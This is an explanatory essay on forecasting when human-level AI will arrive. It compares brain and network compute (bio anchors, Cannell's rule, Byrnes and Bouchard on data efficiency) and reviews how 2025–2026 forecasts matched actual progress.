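Bayes' rule gives a way to check the argument. An observation changes the odds of a hypothesis by the ratio of two probabilities:

new odds = old odds × P(observation if simple scaling suffices) / P(observation if it does not)

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that simple scaling suffices. The chance that brains would look complex and mysterious might be 95% if it does and 99% if it doesn't. Observing that brains do look this way gives a likelihood ratio of 0.96, which lowers the forecaster's confidence in scaling from 50% to 49%. Kokotajlo is right that this is almost nothing, though finding that brains were simple would have been strong evidence for scaling, so not finding this must be slight evidence against it.

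A measured gap between brains and networks can be stronger evidence than a general sense that the brain is mysterious. By the Chinchilla formula, unlimited parameters would cut the data a compute-optimal network needs by less than a factor of ten, while people need at least hundreds of times less text than networks do. This gap would be somewhat surprising if brains were only large networks with long training. A forecaster who gives the gap a 30% chance under that hypothesis, and a 60% chance if brains have a better method, should lower the hypothesis's probability from one half to one third. These probabilities are only illustrative, but the example shows why one difference that size and training don't explain is more useful than a list of differences between brains and networks.

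Even then, the evidence bears on whether brains have a better method, which AI may not need. Kokotajlo says an objector must argue both that powerful AI requires some property of the brain and that engineers won't work out how to supply it soon after AI systems have enough size and training. In 1895, someone could have argued persuasively that flight required a bird's energy efficiency or its control in the air. Planes turned out not to need the efficiency, and engineers solved the control problem.

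### Objections to the analogy

Readers of Kokotajlo's essay raised several objections. One was that an optimist could make the same argument with nuclear fusion instead of flight, saying that the Sun proves fusion is possible, that temperature and pressure are the key variables, and that stronger magnets will solve the remaining problems. Physicists have pursued that plan for decades, and fusion still doesn't power homes. Kokotajlo had called flight weak evidence and asked for a wider study of machines with natural counterparts. Without such a study, forecasters can choose whichever example supports the answer they prefer.

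Another reader pointed out that birds, bats, insects and pterosaurs all evolved flight separately, while human-level intelligence evolved only once, which suggests that flight is the easier problem. But given the disadvantages of a long childhood that Shulman describes, intelligence may be rare because it seldom benefits an animal overall, rather than because the design is hard to find. Nobody has established which explanation is right, so the objection still weakens the analogy.

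The most instructive reply pointed out an engineering mistake. To show that enough power can replace insight, Kokotajlo had described a crude U-shaped craft with rotors on its tips, kept upright by its low centre of gravity. But hanging the weight below the rotors does not stabilise such a craft. Kokotajlo admitted the mistake and stood by the general point. Still, the example shows that control was a separate problem, which a stronger engine could at best make easier to solve. Similarly, scale could make it easier to find a way for AI to keep learning on the job without itself providing one.

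### The brain as a yardstick

Some forecasters use the brain to estimate how much computation human-level AI would take. The best-known attempt is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra estimated how fast developers' computing power was growing, adjusted for better algorithms, and calculated when it would reach several possible levels that human-level AI might require, which she called anchors.

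The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs while growing up and learning. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for 10⁹ seconds (about 32 years), it comes to

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP

Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, widens this to 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP. The evolution anchor adds up the computation done by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary past, nearly all of it in nematodes, which are tiny worms. Cotra's total was about 10⁴¹ FLOP, though Astral Codex Ten gives 10⁴⁵.

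The neural-network anchors lie in between. They use scaling laws to estimate how much training a network would need if it computed about as much per second as a brain. The result depends on the horizon, which is how long the network must act before its performance can be measured. A year is about 30 million seconds, so a network with a one-year horizon takes about 30 million times as much compute to train as one with a one-second horizon, if both need the same number of training examples.

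Cannell proposed a simpler rule in 2022. He holds that the ability of a well-designed system, living or artificial, is roughly proportional to its total training compute:

P = C × T

P is the product of C, the number of operations in each step, and T, the number of steps in training. A honey bee has about 10⁹ synapses, each carrying 100 signals per second over the 10⁶ seconds the bee takes to mature, so its P is 10¹⁷. By similar estimates, a lizard has a P of 10¹⁹, a raven 2 × 10²² and a person 10²⁵. Cannell placed artificial systems on the same scale, extrapolated the growth of training compute, and gave a 75% chance of human-level AI by 2032.

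| System or yardstick | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 6 × 10²³ |
| Human lifetime at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10²⁴ |
| Human lifetime, Cannell's estimate | 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4 (2023), at 70 times GPT-3 | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Recent leading models, Ostrovsky's figure | 10²⁶ |
| All of evolution, Cotra's estimate | 10⁴¹ |

GPT-4 used about 20 times the simple lifetime total and twice Cannell's figure for a person, but it fell well short of human ability in most kinds of work. Matching a brain's compute was therefore not enough with the methods of 2023. Cotra had not assumed that it would be. She estimated that AI would be about 2.5 orders of magnitude, or 300 times, worse than the brain, according to a reader's comment relayed in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Multiplying the lifetime total by 300 gives 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about three times Ostrovsky's figure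 for recent models. That looks like a much better forecast, but a correction of that size is a guess about engineering, and facts about the brain don't help estimate it.

Cannell's rule is simple but hard to test. His examples cover fourteen orders of magnitude, from a roundworm to a person, and almost any measure that grows with size would put them in a sensible order. His comparisons between animals and programs are loose. For instance, he places a program that plays Minecraft somewhere between a cat and a raven. The human figure also depends on the signal rate used. Cannell counts every synapse at about 100 signals per second, because a conventional network would need roughly that many operations to do the same work. At the brain's average rate of about one signal per second, a person's total would be 2 × 10²³, and GPT-3 would already have exceeded it. Cannell treats compute mainly as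 a limit on ability and says that new algorithms may be needed too. This view is more plausible than the claim that ability is strictly proportional to compute.

### What the retrospective found

Cotra's report predicted human-level AI in the 2050s, which now looks late to many forecasters. According to Astral Codex Ten, most of the error came from underestimating the growth of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), not from anything to do with the brain. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. Epoch AI's data put the actual growth at 10.7-fold, combining 3.6-fold growth in compute with a 3-fold gain from better algorithms. Over five years, effective compute would grow 600-fold at Cotra's rate and 140,000-fold at the measured rate.

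Cotra had expected algorithms to improve by only about 30% a year. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network, had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for human-level AI because nobody could yet measure progress towards it directly. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on her estimate of algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

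At a growth rate of 10.7-fold a year, a hundredfold error in the estimate of the brain's computation moves the forecast by only about two years. The whole of Carlsmith's range, a factor of 10,000, moves it by about four. The rate at which algorithms improve matters more than how much a synapse computes, which forecasters have argued about at length.

A later version of the model, which includes AI speeding up its own development, gives a date of 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers. Astral Codex Ten treats this as a partial vindication because it agrees with current opinion, but the corrected model will have passed a test only if human-level AI arrives at about that time. The retrospective is better evidence for the narrower claim that measurable growth in compute and algorithms has tracked progress since 2020 better than most critics expected.

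### One gap, two forecasts

Byrnes and Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, both think today's algorithms lack something fundamental that brains have. From this, Byrnes infers that human-level AI could be very cheap to run, while Bouchard infers that it is far away.

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance see language models as being on a smooth path to superintelligence. He expects a different kind of AI, which learns more like a brain. He thinks one consumer gaming graphics card will be enough to run a human-level AI at human speed once someone finds the algorithm. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* gives his reasoning. He starts from Carlsmith's count of signals between neurons and adjusts it modestly downwards. He also estimates that the brain's 100 trillion synapses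 hold at most about 100 billion bits of incompressible learned information, or 12.5 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a good gaming card.

Training would take longer, because a card that runs such an AI at human speed needs 20 years to give it 20 years of experience. A thousand cards could do this in about a week, but only if they could divide the experience among them. That may be hard, because much of what people learn depends on what they learned earlier. A high-end gaming card from 2020 runs at roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Twenty years of training at that speed would take 6 × 10²² FLOP, about 1/1,600 of the compute used to train a recent leading model. If Byrnes is right, developers already own far more hardware than they would need, and a single discovery could bring very rapid progress.

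One reply to Byrnes is that the first version of a new algorithm will probably be inefficient, so somebody would build a useful system in a large data centre well before anyone could train one on a gaming GPU. This seems likely, because most methods in the field needed less compute after they first worked. The delay would give other people some warning, though perhaps only a year or so.

Bouchard gives human-level AI less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of arriving before the end of 2032. The main example of slow learning is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, which by Bouchard's account played 60,000 years of games against itself. Bouchard generously allows a professional player 23 years of practice, which makes people about 2,600 times as fast at learning the game. Knoche gives 13,300 years for AlphaStar, which would make the ratio about 580. Bouchard argues that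 scale cannot make up for slow learning, because many skills, such as psychotherapy, leave few records to train on, and in many jobs the situation changes before a slow learner can adapt.

Later results have weakened part of this argument. Late in 2025 Bouchard asked why no language model had produced a correct and novel idea in any scientific field, and doubted that a millionfold increase in scale would change this. Within a year, AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics. The point about jobs that keep changing has held up better, since a model's parameters still normally stay fixed after release.

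The stated probability also seems much too low given Bouchard's own premises. Bouchard grants that nobody knows whether the missing knowledge will come soon or take more than a century. If the discovery were equally likely in any of the next 200 years, it would have a 3.5% chance of coming in the first seven, which is 35 times Bouchard's upper limit. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* makes the more defensible claim that the date is hard to predict because it depends on progress in basic research. The essay also says that language models have made no progress at all on data efficiency, generalisation or reliability, which is difficult to reconcile with the results of 2026.

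Byrnes has said that his view is compatible with Bouchard's. A missing algorithm could run efficiently and still be hard to find. The brain's efficiency is some evidence about how efficiently such an algorithm could run, but little evidence about how long researchers will take to discover it.

### Does AI need the brain's efficiency?

Because developers can copy a model, its copies can share the work of learning a job. Suppose a person learns a job in a year and a model needs a thousand times as much experience. Working at the same time, 10,000 copies would collect that thousand years of experience in about five weeks, so the model could learn the job sooner than the person if a developer can combine what the copies learn.

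This doesn't work for rare jobs. If the world has room for only ten copies in some role, they need a century to collect the same experience. Kokotajlo develops this into the best version of the case for data efficiency. Unlike call centres and truck driving, running a company, leading an army and designing new chips don't supply plenty of data. By the time a slow learner had enough experience, its skills would be out of date and it would have made many damaging mistakes. Kokotajlo found this argument persuasive in form but didn't accept it, partly because he had not checked its claims and thought some of them were false.

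Forethought considers the same problem in AI research. The first AI to match human researchers will have many copies that think fast, but it will be worse than people at generalising and at learning from limited data. It will also depend heavily on what people have written about transformers, and a new method will have no textbooks or old code to learn from. Forethought thinks this will slow progress but not stop it from accelerating. If four successive improvements would have taken 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9, 4.5 and 2.25. The total rises from 22.5 months to nearly 34, but each step is still shorter than the one before. This assumes the handicap stays the same, and if each new method were harder to learn than the last, the steps could stop getting shorter.

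### Forecasts and records in 2026

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
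|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
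| AI solves a problem like the Millennium problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd had given a Millennium-type result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He attributes his errors partly to uncertainty about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. Because the misses largely share that cause, they are weaker evidence of a general bias than the same number of independent misses would be. Forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output so far. The largest misses were on tests and proofs, where answers are easy to check. The record is therefore a good reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress on such tasks, but a weaker reason to expect AI to master jobs that people learn by doing.

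Even some aggressive forecasts have come fairly close. AI 2027, a scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote, describes AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised their estimate to about 75%.

Earlier in the year, Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind in November and now thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He cites METR's finding that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year before, mostly because of its own use of AI. Anthropic also reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

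Patel mainly argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI already does well. Ord had objected that AI systems prove theorems but show little sign of asking deep questions or founding new fields. Patel answers that AI developers seldom need these abilities, because they mostly want methods that make training work better, whether or not anyone understands why. However, the comparison is weakened because new training methods are harder to check than proofs. A computer can check a proof quickly, but a method that works in small models may fail in large ones, and finding out can take an expensive training run.

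Patel still thinks people learn far more efficiently than models, but he no longer treats that advantage as a reason to expect a long wait. He now sees it as something for automated researchers to discover.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives roughly a 20% chance that AI will improve itself so fast that it surpasses every human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50% and expects data inefficiency to "melt away" once AI has automated AI research. They disagree mainly about how much software improvements can advance AI with a fixed amount of hardware and real data.

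The brain offers a rough lower limit on the room for improvement. If it runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it learns with 160 times less compute than AI, which shows that much better algorithms are possible, at least with evolution's head start. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, AI would close that gap in less than five years. If the brain runs at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, there is almost no gap to close. Neither estimate shows how quickly automated researchers would find the improvements, which is mostly what Erdil doubts. Even with a median of 2040, he expects AI in 2027 to beat any video game sold on Steam and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
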